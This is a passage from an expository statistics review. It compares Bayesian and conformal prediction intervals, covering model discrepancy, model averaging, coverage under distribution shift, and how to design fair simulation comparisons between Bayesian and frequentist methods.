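The data can't separate θ from δ, because for any value of θ, some discrepancy δ makes up the difference between the model and reality. Unlimited observations would reveal the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy wherever there are data, which is enough for interpolation. Beyond the data, the forecast depends on the prior for δ. If a forecaster kept the fitted line and added a discrepancy centred on zero, its standard deviation at an effort of 10 would have to be at least 0.63 for the 95% interval to reach the true output. The largest misfit between efforts of 0.1 and 4 is only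 0.10, so nothing in the data would suggest a standard deviation that large.

Better prior knowledge about the discrepancy helps in estimating β. O'Hagan required the discrepancy to be zero with zero slope at the origin, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5, as expected of friction. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) reports that this informative prior performed well, but that such strong conditions are hard to obtain in practice. It offers an alternative that outperformed the original method without these conditions. However, one version of the alternative uses the exact area between the machine's output and the ideal line (−0.6035), which nobody could calculate without knowing the true output.

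The problem is harder when simulators are slow to run. *Hyper-differential sensitivity analysis with respect to model discrepancy* (2026) corrects a fast model with a few runs of an accurate one. Infinitely many settings of the discrepancy fit those runs exactly, and the choice among them depends on the prior in the directions that the runs don't inform. mogp-emulator's *Discussion* recommends asking experts about the discrepancy when observations are few. That can work if the experts understand why the model is wrong, as they do with friction. It is much less promising for an error nobody has thought of, such as the neighbour's pump.

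### Averaging and checking models

Another Bayesian reply is to average several models, weighting each by its posterior probability. This accounts for uncertainty about which candidate is right, which AutoARIMA's intervals ignored, but it needs a candidate close to the truth. Suppose readings are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the only two models put the mean at 1 and at −1. The models are equally wrong and start with equal weights. After 100 readings, the log of the odds between them is twice the sum of the readings and has a standard deviation of 20, so there is an 88% chance that one model will have more than 95% of the weight.

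The averaged interval then has nearly the same coverage as the favoured model's interval, which is 83%. Fixed equal weights would give an interval of ±2.65 and 99% coverage, but the posterior doesn't keep the weights equal. *Bayesian averaging of computer models with domain discrepancies* (2019) combines model averaging with discrepancy terms in nuclear physics. It also warns that mixing different kinds of measurement can critically affect both the fitting and the averaging.

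A forecaster can also look for signs that the model is wrong. In a posterior predictive check, she simulates new datasets from the fitted model and compares some feature of them with the real data. The hydrologist could detect the problem by comparing variances, because her 100 readings have a variance near 2, whereas simulated datasets have variances of about 1, give or take 0.14. She couldn't detect it by comparing averages, because the model fits the average whatever the data are. For the check to help, she has to choose a feature that the model doesn't automatically reproduce, and she has to be able to change the model if it fails. Cross-validation predicts each observation from the others, so no forecast is tested on a value used to make it. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection* recommends it for checking a single model as well as for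 comparing several.

Neither check can test a forecast for conditions outside the range of the data, and even within that range an error may be too small to detect. O'Hagan notes that it takes a lot of data to see any curvature in the machine's output. With 91 observations and noise of 0.25, a 5% significance test for curvature would detect it only about 40% of the time, yet the same curvature cuts coverage to about 65% at an effort of 6.

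## Conformal prediction around a Bayesian model

Melev and Kauermann used a second dataset to correct a wrong model's intervals, but the coverage still fell slightly short of the nominal level. Conformal prediction makes the same kind of correction exactly. It works with forecasts from any model, Bayesian or not, and its average coverage holds even if the model is wrong. It assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the observations, including the next one, carries no information.

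### How it works

Suppose the shop manager fits a model to some of her records and keeps 19 other months, chosen at random, out of the fit. She then takes four steps:

1. Score each held-out month by how unusual it is. The simplest score is the distance between the model's forecast and actual sales.
2. Pick a candidate value y for next month's sales and score it in the same way.
3. Rank the candidate's score among all 20 scores, from smallest to largest.
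4. Keep y if its rank is 19 or lower. The values she keeps form the 95% prediction interval.

She rejects a value only if it differs from the forecast by more than the largest forecast error in the held-out months. If the forecast is 100 units and that error was 23, the interval runs from 77 to 123.

The proof of coverage is short. With m held-out observations, let k be (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, and keep every candidate whose rank is at most k. The actual value Y also has a score. The manager fitted the model without Y or any held-out month, so exchangeability of the data makes the m + 1 scores exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the score of Y is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1. Therefore

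P(Y ∈ C) = P(rank of Y ≤ k) = k/(m + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Ties can only raise the coverage. A bad model makes large errors on the held-out months, which widens the interval but keeps coverage at or above the nominal level. With 30 held-out observations and a nominal level of 90%, the conformal rule allows two misses, one fewer than Melev and Kauermann allowed, and coverage is 28/31, or just over 90%.

This version is called split conformal prediction. Full conformal prediction holds out no data. For each candidate y, the forecaster adds y to the n records, refits the model, and ranks the candidate's score among all n + 1 scores. The proof still works as long as the fitting procedure treats the n + 1 observations alike, but the model has to be refitted for every candidate.

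### The price when data are scarce

With 19 held-out months, k is 0.95 × 20 = 19, so the largest held-out error sets the limits. With 18, k is 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19. There are only 18 held-out errors, so the 95% interval is the whole line. Without an assumption about the distribution, the chance that the next error exceeds all 18 earlier ones is 1/19, or 5.3%, which is more than the 5% that a 95% interval allows. A finite 90% interval needs at least nine held-out observations, and a 99% interval needs at least 99. Full conformal prediction has the same minimums, but they apply to the whole dataset.

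Nineteen held-out observations are enough to make a 95% conformal interval finite, but its coverage still depends heavily on which observations are held out. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that, without ties, coverage given a particular held-out set follows a beta distribution. For 19 observations, its mean is 95% and its standard deviation is 4.8 percentage points, and about one held-out set in seven gives an interval with coverage below 90%. With 99 observations, the standard deviation is 2.2 points and only one set in 40 gives coverage below 90%.

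A Bayesian interval exists at any sample size. With four months of records and the prior 1/σ, it extends 3.56s either side of the average. This is also the frequentist t interval, so the assumption of normality, not Bayes' rule, makes a finite interval possible. With an informative prior, a Bayesian can make an interval with no records, but its coverage then depends entirely on the prior and the model.

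### The posterior predictive density as the score

A forecaster can combine Bayesian and conformal prediction by using a Bayesian model to compute the conformal scores. Fong and Holmes score each observation by its posterior predictive density, and a low density means the observation is unusual. A candidate value stays in the interval if its density is not among the lowest. Under suitable conditions, a closely related score produces the optimal regions that Hoff derived.

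Full conformal prediction with this score seems to require a new posterior for every candidate. Fong and Holmes avoid that by noting how one extra observation changes the posterior. If Z is the existing data and x holds the predictors for the new case, Bayes' rule gives

π(θ | Z, x, y) ∝ π(θ | Z) f(y | x, θ).

So a forecaster who already has draws θ₁, …, θ_T from the posterior can keep them and give draw t the weight

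wₜ = f(y | x, θₜ) / Σₛ f(y | x, θₛ).

The score of observation i is then Σₜ wₜ f(yᵢ | xᵢ, θₜ), and only the weights change from one candidate to the next. Cross-validation uses a similar shortcut to remove an observation, but it is less stable because it divides by f, which can be close to zero, instead of multiplying by it. The approximation can still fail if the new observation would change the posterior a lot, because few of the old draws would then have much weight.

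### Good and bad priors

Fong and Holmes tested the method on a regression that predicts how diabetes progressed in 442 patients, and on another that predicts house prices in Boston. They split each dataset at random 50 times, fitting on 70% and testing on the rest, with a nominal level of 80%. Widths are in standard deviations of the outcome:

| Data and prior | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian width | Conformal coverage | Conformal width |
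|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, reasonable prior | 80.6% | 1.84 | 80.8% | 1.87 |
| Diabetes, prior for noise far too low | 56.3% | 1.14 | 80.9% | 1.87 |
| Diabetes, prior forcing coefficients towards zero | 77.9% | 2.56 | 80.9% | 2.60 |
| Boston, reasonable prior | 86.0% | 1.35 | 80.0% | 1.12 |
| Boston, prior for noise far too low | 72.8% | 0.96 | 79.9% | 1.13 |

The two bad priors affect the conformal interval very differently. The noise prior has a scale of 0.02, although the actual noise standard deviation is about 0.7. This makes the Bayesian interval much too narrow, but it hardly changes which patients look more unusual than others, so the conformal width stays at 1.87. The bad prior on the coefficients makes the forecasts worse. Conformal prediction can't undo that, so its interval is 39% wider than with the reasonable prior.

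A noise prior that wrong is an extreme test, and a less dogmatic prior would also have solved the problem. The Boston result is better evidence for the method because the prior there was reasonable. House prices have some very large errors, which inflate the model's estimate of the noise. The conformal interval was 17% narrower and had almost exactly the right coverage.

For the diabetes data, sampling from the posterior took 22 to 27 seconds. Computing the intervals for all 133 test patients took about 0.5 seconds more with the Bayesian method and 0.7 with the conformal one. Full conformal prediction with the lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients, took 11.5 seconds with a fixed penalty. Choosing the penalty again for every candidate outcome would have taken about 17 minutes. The Bayesian calculations ran on a graphics processor and the lasso on a CPU, which exaggerates the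 difference in speed.

Correct coverage isn't always an improvement. In a third test, the model classified breast tumours as benign or malignant, again at a nominal level of 80%. The Bayesian sets had 99.0% coverage and the conformal sets 81.2%, but the conformal method reached that figure by returning an empty set for 18.6% of tumours. When the Bayesian method gave a single answer, it was wrong only 1.1% of the time, so a doctor would have little reason to prefer the conformal sets, even though they were better calibrated.

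*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via Decision-Theoretic Threshold Selection* (Wu, Lohmanova and colleagues, 2026) repeated the diabetes test with about 232 patients for fitting instead of 309. With the same bad noise prior, Bayesian coverage fell to 49.2%, while five conformal methods averaged between 78.8% and 80.8%. The width of Fong and Holmes's intervals varied less than half as much between splits as the width of split conformal intervals.

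Deliu and Liseo compared conformal and Bayesian prediction intervals on discrete data. They simulated 20 observations, each the number of successes in 20 trials with a success rate of 0.7, and made 90% intervals for the next observation. Under Jeffreys' prior, the conformal methods had no clear advantage over the ordinary Bayesian interval, and the split versions were more variable. When strong priors conflicted with the data, Bayesian coverage fell below 90%, while conformal coverage stayed at or above 90% but the intervals grew wider.

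They plot these results without tabulating them, but a direct calculation shows the size of the effect. A prior centred on a success rate of 0.3 and worth 400 trials, as many as in the data, pulls the estimate to about 0.5. The Bayesian interval then runs from 6 or 7 successes to 13 or 14 and contains the outcome only about half the time. The conformal interval, with distance from the posterior predictive mean as its score, typically runs from about 3 to 17. Someone who knew the true rate could use 11 to 17. The conformal interval has to reach 17 from a centre near 10, and because the score is symmetric, it extends just as far below the centre, where the extra width is useless.

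Deliu and Liseo also describe a Bayesian form of split conformal prediction and report that they found no earlier work on it. However, *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) already describes using the posterior predictive density as the score and setting the threshold with held-out data.

A better prior can limit the extra width. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) puts a prior on the average error of an existing model. The prior peaks at zero but has heavy tails, so it has little influence when the held-out errors are clearly biased. In one test, a model trained on photographs of people aged 18 to 50 estimated the ages of people over 50. With ten held-out photographs of the older group, a conventional prior centred on zero gave 90% intervals 75% wider than the heavy-tailed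 prior did. For people aged 18 to 50, the two widths were almost equal. Tests with five held-out photographs had to lower the nominal level to 83% to get finite intervals.

### Conformal prediction as Bayesian quadrature

*Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) derives the conformal rule from a Bayesian argument. Quadrature means computing an integral numerically, and Bayesian quadrature treats the function being integrated as uncertain. Here the integral is the average loss on future cases, where the loss could be 1 if the interval misses the outcome and 0 if it contains it. This average is the area under the curve formed by sorting all possible losses from the lowest percentile to the highest.

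The m held-out losses are points on this curve, but their percentiles are unknown. If the losses are independent draws from a continuous distribution, their percentiles behave like m points scattered uniformly between 0 and 1. The gaps between neighbouring points then follow a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1, whatever the distribution of the losses. Snell and Griffiths assume the worst possible curve between the known points, so they don't need to choose a prior for its shape. This gives a distribution for an upper bound on the average loss.

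For prediction intervals, the loss is the chance that the interval misses the outcome. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of m scores, that chance has a mean of 1 − k/(m + 1), and requiring the mean to be at most α gives the conformal rule. Snell and Griffiths instead use the whole distribution of that chance and require, for example, a 95% probability that it is at most 5%. Meeting that requirement takes at least 59 held-out observations. With 19, the probability is only 62%.

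In a simulation with ten held-out losses and a limit of 0.4 on the average loss, the standard conformal method exceeded the limit in 20.92% of 10,000 trials, and the paper's method did so in 0.11%. The target was 5%, so the paper's method was much more cautious than necessary, and its average loss was less than half the limit. In a labelling task with 1,000 held-out images, the rates were 43.76% for the standard method and 5.11% for the paper's method, whose label sets were only 4% larger.

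The argument is less Bayesian than it looks, because the Dirichlet distribution describes the gaps before anyone sees the losses. Someone with a definite prior for the losses would generally reach a different distribution after seeing them. Snell and Griffiths's distribution is closer to the confidence distributions used in meta-analysis than to a Bayesian posterior.

Wu and colleagues use the same stricter rule in their own method. On the diabetes data, they aimed for at least 80% of held-out sets to give at least 80% coverage. With 77 held-out patients, that should raise average coverage to about 84%. They report 80.0%, which suggests that roughly half of the held-out sets fell short.

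### Groups inside the average

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage on average over cases as well as over datasets. Suppose a chain has 900 shops where the forecast errors have a standard deviation of 5 units and 100 shops where it is 20. With plenty of held-out data, a single split conformal interval for all the shops extends about 14.5 units either side of the forecast. It contains 95% of outcomes overall, but 99.6% in the steady shops and 53% in the volatile ones.

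If the chain knows the groups, it can rank scores within each one. Fong and Holmes tested this on five simulated groups of ten observations. Their model assumed the same noise in every group, but the true noise differed. The nominal level was 80%:

| Group | True noise | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian width | Conformal coverage | Conformal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.24 | 82.6% | 3.65 | 78.6% | 4.01 |
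| 2 | 2.30 | 52.2% | 3.61 | 81.2% | 7.27 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 97.4% | 3.59 | 82.4% | 2.28 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 100% | 3.57 | 83.6% | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.11 | 82.6% | 3.61 | 79.6% | 3.47 |
| All | | 83.0% | 3.61 | 81.1% | 3.65 |

The overall figures barely differ, but the Bayesian interval missed almost half the outcomes in the noisiest group. Giving each group its own noise level in the Bayesian model could also fix this. When the noise really was equal across groups, the Bayesian intervals had 79.8% coverage and the conformal ones were 13% wider.

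The minimum sample size now applies to each group. Ten observations allow a finite interval at levels up to 91%, so a 95% interval would be the whole real line. In Fong and Holmes's data on radon in Minnesota homes, about half of the 85 counties had four measurements or fewer. Four measurements allow a finite interval only up to the 80% level, and one measurement only up to 50%. The Bayesian model still gives these counties finite intervals at any level because it also uses data from the other counties.

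A forecaster cannot guarantee coverage for every individual case by dividing the data into ever smaller groups. Deliu and Liseo cite a theorem that an interval with guaranteed coverage at every value of a continuous predictor must be infinitely long unless the forecaster makes assumptions about the distribution.

### When the future differs from the past

Most time series aren't exchangeable, because they have trends, seasons or persistent shocks. If the manager has ample records with normal errors and demand then jumps by two standard deviations, her 95% conformal interval will contain only 48% of later sales, however many earlier months she held out. Gardner also couldn't have identified which of his series were about to change direction by ranking past errors.

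*Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) is an early large study of coverage under shifted data. It tested approximate Bayesian neural networks and several alternatives, without conformal prediction. On nine regression datasets with no shift, Gaussian processes and one family of Bayesian approximations had average coverage above 95%. Ensembles of networks and dropout, which switches off parts of a network at random, had much lower coverage. But the study computed the intervals for these two methods from the spread of the networks' predictions. As described, this leaves out the noise in individual outcomes, which makes the intervals too narrow.

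Kompa and colleagues tested the methods on shifted data only for image classification, where they rotated, moved or corrupted the pictures. The methods usually returned larger sets of labels as the shift grew, but under moderate shifts the sets didn't grow enough to maintain coverage.

Later work has added conformal methods to such tests, and they also lose coverage under distribution shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compares conformal and Bayesian methods on seven datasets. Without a shift, all four conformal methods had coverage of at least 94.6% on every dataset, and the Bayesian neural networks came close to 95%. A Gaussian process averaged 93% but fell to 86% on one dataset. Interval scores did not differ significantly between methods. Coverage declined under a mild shift and dropped sharply under a severe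 one, where every method that gave predictions for all cases fell below the nominal level.

If only the mix of cases changes, for example towards more volatile shops, a forecaster can restore the guarantee by weighting the held-out scores, provided she can estimate how the mix has changed. If the relationship between the predictors and the outcome changes, she can use the adaptive method that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, which widens later intervals after a miss and narrows them after a hit. This follows Dawid's advice to revise forecasts as misses accumulate. The method brings long-run average coverage close to the nominal level, but it can still produce long runs of misses and intervals too wide to use.

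*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested the adaptive method on business records from before and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The method restored average coverage but made the prediction sets much less informative. Two standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task, including those where ordinary conformal prediction still worked well, so a forecaster could not use them to decide when to switch to the adaptive method.

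## What makes a comparison fair

Anyone who compares prediction intervals has to choose the test cases, the prior, the competing method and the measure of success. Each of these choices can determine the result before any data are collected.

### Where the true parameters come from

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true parameters. If she draws them from the Bayesian's prior, the Bayesian interval's average coverage must equal the nominal level, so the test can reveal a programming error but not a bad prior. If she instead fixes the parameters at one value after another, she can see where coverage drops.

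Samaniego and Reneau (1994), in *Toward a Reconciliation of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches to Point Estimation*, asked how good a prior must be for the Bayesian to win. In their contest, the true parameter comes from a distribution that neither side knows, and the lower average squared error wins. Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, set out the result for a single true value θ. The frequentist estimate is unbiased with variance σ². The Bayesian estimate is a weighted average that gives weight a to the frequentist estimate and 1 − a to a prior guess θ₀. Its mean squared error is a²σ² + (1 − a)²(θ − θ₀)², which is below σ² if

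(θ − θ₀)²/σ² < (1 + a)/(1 − a).

The right-hand side is never less than 1, so a guess within one standard error of the truth wins at any weight. It also grows without limit as a approaches 1, so even a very bad guess wins if the Bayesian gives it little enough weight. With a = 0.8, a guess almost three standard errors from the truth still wins.

For a normal prior with standard deviation σ₀, a is σ₀²/(σ² + σ₀²), and the condition becomes

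|θ − θ₀| < σ₀√(1 + 1/a).

The Bayesian estimate therefore has the smaller mean squared error whenever the truth lies within 1.41 prior standard deviations of the prior mean, regardless of the amount of data, and the limit is wider when data are scarce. The same condition applies to point forecasts, because the future value's variance adds equally to both errors. In the earlier example with one normal observation and the prior N(0, 1), a is 0.5 and the limit is 1.73. The Bayesian prediction interval had the better interval score up to almost the same distance, about 1.75.

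If the true value is drawn from the prior, its average squared distance from the prior mean is σ₀². This is always within the limit, so the Bayesian method is sure to do better on average. If a researcher tests only true values three prior standard deviations from the prior mean, the frequentist method does better in all but the smallest samples.

Real priors can be good enough for a Bayesian estimate to beat a frequentist one. Samaniego asked 99 students to guess what proportion of the pages in an edition of *Of Human Bondage* begin with a word of six or more letters, and to choose how much weight to give the data, which would be a random sample of ten pages. According to Neath and Langenfeld, 88 of the 99 Bayesian estimates beat the sample proportion. But the sample proportion is easy to beat with only ten pages, because its standard error is 14.5 percentage points, and 66 students guessed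 within that distance of the true figure, 30%.

To make a comparison fair, researchers should test the methods on a grid of fixed parameter values that extends well beyond the region where the prior is accurate, and report how plausible each value is. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, expect a good method to do well at each true value and advise against averaging over them. They reviewed 100 simulation studies from one volume of *Statistics in Medicine*. Of the 97 that generated data from a parametric model, 69 chose the parameter values without using any real data. They single out one study, which took its settings from 14,886 actual meta-analyses, as the most careful example.

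### What the prior knows

A prior gives the Bayesian information that the frequentist doesn't have. In the example with one observation, the prior N(0, 1) carries as much weight as a second observation, so comparing the Bayesian interval with the standard frequentist one in effect compares two observations with one. Removing the prior information, as simulations of small meta-analyses did when they tested only "noninformative" priors, is no fairer, because the ability to use earlier knowledge is a major reason to choose a Bayesian method.

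A researcher can separate the effect of the prior information from the effect of the method by running the Bayesian model twice, once with the informative prior and once with a default one. The difference between the two runs measures the effect of the information, and the difference between the default run and the frequentist interval measures the effect of the method. For a normal mean, the flat prior reproduces the frequentist interval, so the method has no effect and all of the improvement in the score comes from the informative prior.

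The frequentist can often use the same information too, by entering it as extra observations or by using Hoff's method.

Both sides should also use only information a forecaster could have had at the time. Morris and colleagues warn that simulation studies can fail to separate what the simulation's designer knows from the information available to the estimator. A prior centred on the simulated truth breaks this rule, as does an epidemic prior based on later studies of the same outbreak. The simplest safeguard is to write the prior down, with a date, before generating the data or seeing the outcome.

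### The strength of the opponent

Political scientists often use surveys of thousands of people in a dozen or so countries to study how features of a country affect its citizens' opinions. They fit multilevel models, which allow for differences between countries as well as between people. When they estimate the effect of a country-level feature, the number of countries matters far more than the number of people.

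In *How Many Countries for Multilevel Modeling?*, Stegmueller (2013) compared Bayesian and frequentist multilevel models by simulation. With fewer than 20 countries, the frequentist estimates appeared biased and their confidence intervals were much too narrow. He recommended Bayesian methods instead.

Martin Elff and colleagues reran the simulations for a reply published in 2021, and gave the frequentist side two standard improvements. Ordinary maximum likelihood underestimates the variance between countries, for much the same reason that dividing by n instead of n − 1 underestimates a sample variance. Restricted maximum likelihood largely corrects this. They also replaced the normal multiplier, 1.96, with one from a t distribution, whose degrees of freedom are the number of countries minus the number of country-level variables minus one. With five countries and one such variable, the multiplier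 is 3.18. The table gives the largest shortfall in coverage that they found for 95% confidence intervals in the linear model:

| Estimation method | Multiplier | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Normal | 17.8 points |
| Restricted maximum likelihood | Normal | 9.2 points |
| Maximum likelihood | t | 3.9 points |
| Restricted maximum likelihood | t | Close to zero |

They also reanalysed Stegmueller's real example, on support for the European Union in 14 countries. The improved confidence intervals were nearly identical to the Bayesian credible intervals.

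These results concern parameters, but prediction studies can have the same weakness. The time-series simulations, for example, did not include the parametric bootstrap. In meta-analysis, the interval by Kronthaler and Held is a much stronger comparator than one that plugs in a single estimate of the between-study variance.

Stegmueller compared Bayesian methods with a frequentist approach in common use, since popular programs used maximum likelihood and the normal multiplier by default. His coverage results were a useful warning to people who relied on those defaults, but they could not show that Bayesian methods are better than frequentist ones. Morris and colleagues recommend testing "serious contenders" and leaving out methods already known to be flawed, unless people still use them widely. A fair comparison can include the common default as long as it also includes the best available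 method from each school.

The competing method also has to work as intended. Morris and colleagues suggest including methods with known properties, because an unexpected result from one of them points to a coding error. This check might have caught the probable fault in the likelihood-based intervals for overdispersed counts. When a fit fails, they suggest evaluating the whole procedure an analyst would follow, including the simpler model she would try next. Every method then returns an interval for every dataset, so nobody has to decide whether a failure counts as a miss.

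### Same coverage, different intervals

Two methods can have the same overall coverage and still differ greatly in how much a user should trust a particular interval. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a lost-submarine example adapted from older papers. The submarine is 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch at its midpoint. Two bubbles rise from random points along its length, and rescuers have one chance to drop a line to the hatch.

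The hatch must be within 5 metres of both bubbles, so if the bubbles are d metres apart, it can be up to 5 − d/2 metres either side of their midpoint. That limit is half a metre when the bubbles are 9 metres apart and 4.75 metres when they are half a metre apart.

Morey and colleagues compare four intervals for the hatch, all with 50% coverage. The first always extends 1.46 metres either side of the midpoint between the bubbles. The second runs from one bubble to the other. The third does the same but leaves out impossible locations when the bubbles are more than 5 metres apart. The fourth is the Bayesian interval under a flat prior, which covers the middle half of the possible locations.

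For a given d, the distance from the midpoint to the hatch is equally likely to take any value up to 5 − d/2. An interval's coverage is therefore its half-width divided by 5 − d/2, up to a maximum of 100%. Averaging over d gives the widths and interval scores in the last two columns (at the 50% level, the score charges 4 points per metre for a miss):

| Interval | Overall coverage | Bubbles 0.5 m apart | Bubbles 9 m apart | Average width | Interval score |
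|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint ± 1.46 m | 50% | 31% | 100% | 2.9 m | 5.3 |
| Bubble to bubble | 50% | 5% | 100% | 3.3 m | 6.7 |
| Bubble to bubble, possible locations only | 50% | 5% | 100% | 2.5 m | 5.8 |
| Bayesian | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.3 m | 5.0 |

A researcher who required 50% coverage and then chose the shortest average width would pick the third interval. It is also the best by a standard frequentist criterion, since it excludes each wrong location most often. But when the bubbles are close together, which is when the rescuers know least, it is very short and almost always misses the true location. The Bayesian interval has a better interval score, and its width follows the actual uncertainty. A frequentist could arrive at the same interval by requiring 50% coverage separately for each distance between the bubbles. The result therefore depends more on which repetitions the coverage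 is averaged over than on whether the statistician is Bayesian or frequentist.

Morey and colleagues conclude that a confidence level gives no information about the probability that a particular interval is right. Lee (2026) disagrees in *Confidence as Forecast*. He treats the level as a forecast of whether the interval contains the hatch, and scores it by the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for a hit, 0 for a miss). If the rescuers know only that the method has 50% coverage, their best forecast is 50%, with an average penalty of 0.25. They can do better if they also know the width. For example, a bubble-to-bubble interval 2.5 metres wide contains the hatch about 33% of the time, wherever the hatch is. Forecasts that use the width reduced the average penalty to 0.117 in Lee's simulations.

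This refinement needs no prior, but it works only if coverage at a given width is the same for every value of the unknown parameter. Lee calls this a very strong assumption that usually fails in practice. He thinks the nominal level is still the best forecast for many familiar intervals, including those for a normal mean.

Morris and colleagues simulated 30,000 samples of 30 normal observations and computed a 95% t interval for the mean from each. Coverage was 91.5% in the third of samples with the smallest standard errors, 95.5% in the middle third and 98.0% in the third with the largest. They don't consider this a problem, because an analyst with one dataset can't tell which third it belongs to.

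That answer is good for a single shop but less so for a chain. Suppose sales in every shop have a standard deviation close to 10 units, but one manager's five months of records have a standard deviation of 5. Her 95% prediction interval, which extends 3.04 sample standard deviations either side of her sample mean, has only an 83% chance of containing next month's sales. Head office could see from the other shops that her interval is probably too narrow. The Bayesian interval under the prior 1/σ is identical and has the same problem, but a prior based on the other shops would widen it.

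Researchers can check whether coverage varies by grouping intervals by width, or by anything else the user can see, and reporting coverage for each group. They should also report coverage separately for each kind of data, since an average over several time-series processes can look accurate when coverage is too high for some and too low for others.

### When coverage and score disagree

The best-scoring method may not be the one with the right coverage. Take two methods for making 95% intervals:

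| | Width | Miss rate | Average distance of a miss | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4.0 | 5% | 0.5 | 4.0 + 40 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 5.0 |
| Method B | 3.2 | 8% | 0.4 | 3.2 + 40 × 0.08 × 0.4 = 4.5 |

Method B wins on the score, although its coverage is only 92%. A researcher who looked at coverage alone would choose method A.

The same thing happened with the students' priors. Neath and Langenfeld turned each prior into a 95% credible interval for the proportion of long words and compared it with the frequentist interval, using a penalty equal to the interval score divided by 40. The Bayesian interval scored better for 90 of the 99 students, but 14 of those 90 intervals had coverage below 95%. The lowest coverage was 69.4%, for a student who guessed 11% and gave the data a weight of only 0.3. That student's interval still had a 4% better expected score because it was 45% shorter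 than the frequentist one.

Width makes up about 84% of the frequentist interval's expected score in this comparison, so a Bayesian can gain a lot by shortening the interval and lose little when the true value falls just outside it. The effect would be weaker for predictions of a single new value, because most of the width then comes from that value's own variation, which no prior can remove.

Neath and Langenfeld also considered giving every miss the same penalty, however small the miss. They rejected this because the usual Bayesian interval isn't optimal under such a penalty. A Bayesian who gave the data a weight of 0.3 and expected a fixed penalty would make the interval about 15% wider. Judging an interval by a penalty its maker didn't know about is unfair, so the researcher should announce how intervals will be scored before anyone builds one.

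The measure should depend on how people will use the interval. A retailer who loses money in proportion to the size of a shortage has good reason to use the interval score. A laboratory that promises to flag only 5% of healthy patients needs 95% coverage, and should compare widths only among methods that achieve it. Reporting coverage, width and score lets other users apply their own priorities.

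### How many outcomes are enough

Measured coverage is itself an estimate. If a method's true coverage is p and the researcher counts hits over n independent outcomes, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(p(1 − p)/n). For true coverage of 95%:

| Independent outcomes | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 points |
| 100 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points |
| 1,900 | 0.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.2 points |

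A test needs about 1,000 independent outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting that a method's true coverage is 93% instead of 95%. With ten outcomes, measured coverage can't be 95%, because the nearest possible values are 90% and 100%. Ten consecutive days of one epidemic provide even less information, because they aren't independent.

Few researchers report this uncertainty. In the review by Morris and colleagues, 93 of the 100 simulation studies didn't mention it, and only four of the 87 that stated the number of repetitions justified that number. The reasoning can be simple. *A comparison of the statistical performance of different meta-analysis models* used 2,000 repetitions because 1,900 were needed to reach its target standard error of half a point.

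Applying every method to the same simulated datasets makes the comparison more precise. If two methods with about 95% coverage each get their own 1,000 datasets, the estimated difference in coverage has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point. If they share 1,000 datasets, and one interval contains the outcome while the other misses it in only 2% of them, the standard error is 0.45 points.

Chance error can look like bias in a simulation study, as it did in Stegmueller's. In theory, maximum likelihood estimates of these effects are unbiased in linear multilevel models, but in his simulations they were too high in one setting after another with few countries. Elff and colleagues found that he had used 1,000 repetitions and had started the random number generator from the same seed, 12345, in every setting, so much the same chance error appeared each time and looked like a pattern. The bias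 shrank with 10,000 repetitions, and the pattern vanished with a different seed for each setting. Reusing a seed can help when comparing settings, as Morris and colleagues point out, but agreement between those settings is then weak evidence.

### Choices made after seeing the results

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022), in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, show how much better researchers can make a method look by adjusting the comparison as they go. They invented AINET, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. It modifies the elastic net, an established form of penalised regression, in a way they didn't expect to help. In simulations that followed a preregistered plan, AINET performed almost exactly like the elastic net and no better than ordinary logistic regression.

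Then they made AINET look superior in three steps:

1. They changed the simulated data so that only a few variables mattered and one effect was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression in some settings.
2. They removed the elastic net from the comparison, because AINET still had little or no advantage over it.
3. They reported only the settings with few events for each explanatory variable, where AINET looked best.

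A researcher could give a plausible excuse for each step, such as that AINET was designed for data with many variables or that journals want short papers. Pawel and colleagues stress that researchers rarely do such things with bad intentions. People tend to read ambiguous results in their own favour, and journals prefer new methods that outperform existing ones.

Questionable practices in comparing methods include switching the measure of success, changing the rule for failed fits, tuning one method more carefully than its rivals, and choosing the number of repetitions or the random seed to suit the result. When comparing Bayesian and frequentist intervals, researchers can also tune the prior. In a meta-analysis with few studies, a small change to a supposedly neutral prior can turn coverage from too high to too low. A researcher who tries several priors on the test data and reports the best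 one has fitted the prior to that data.

Pawel and colleagues recommend registering a protocol before the main simulations, then recording and dating any later changes. They also suggest hiding the names of the methods until the analysis is fixed, or having one team generate the data and another analyse them. It also helps to work with people who know the rival methods and to look for conditions where one's own method should fail. Pawel and colleagues want journals to publish neutral comparisons, which aim to describe the strengths and weaknesses of existing methods instead of promoting a new one. In meta-analysis, Mátrai and colleagues did something close to a neutral comparison when they independently tested other people's prediction intervals.

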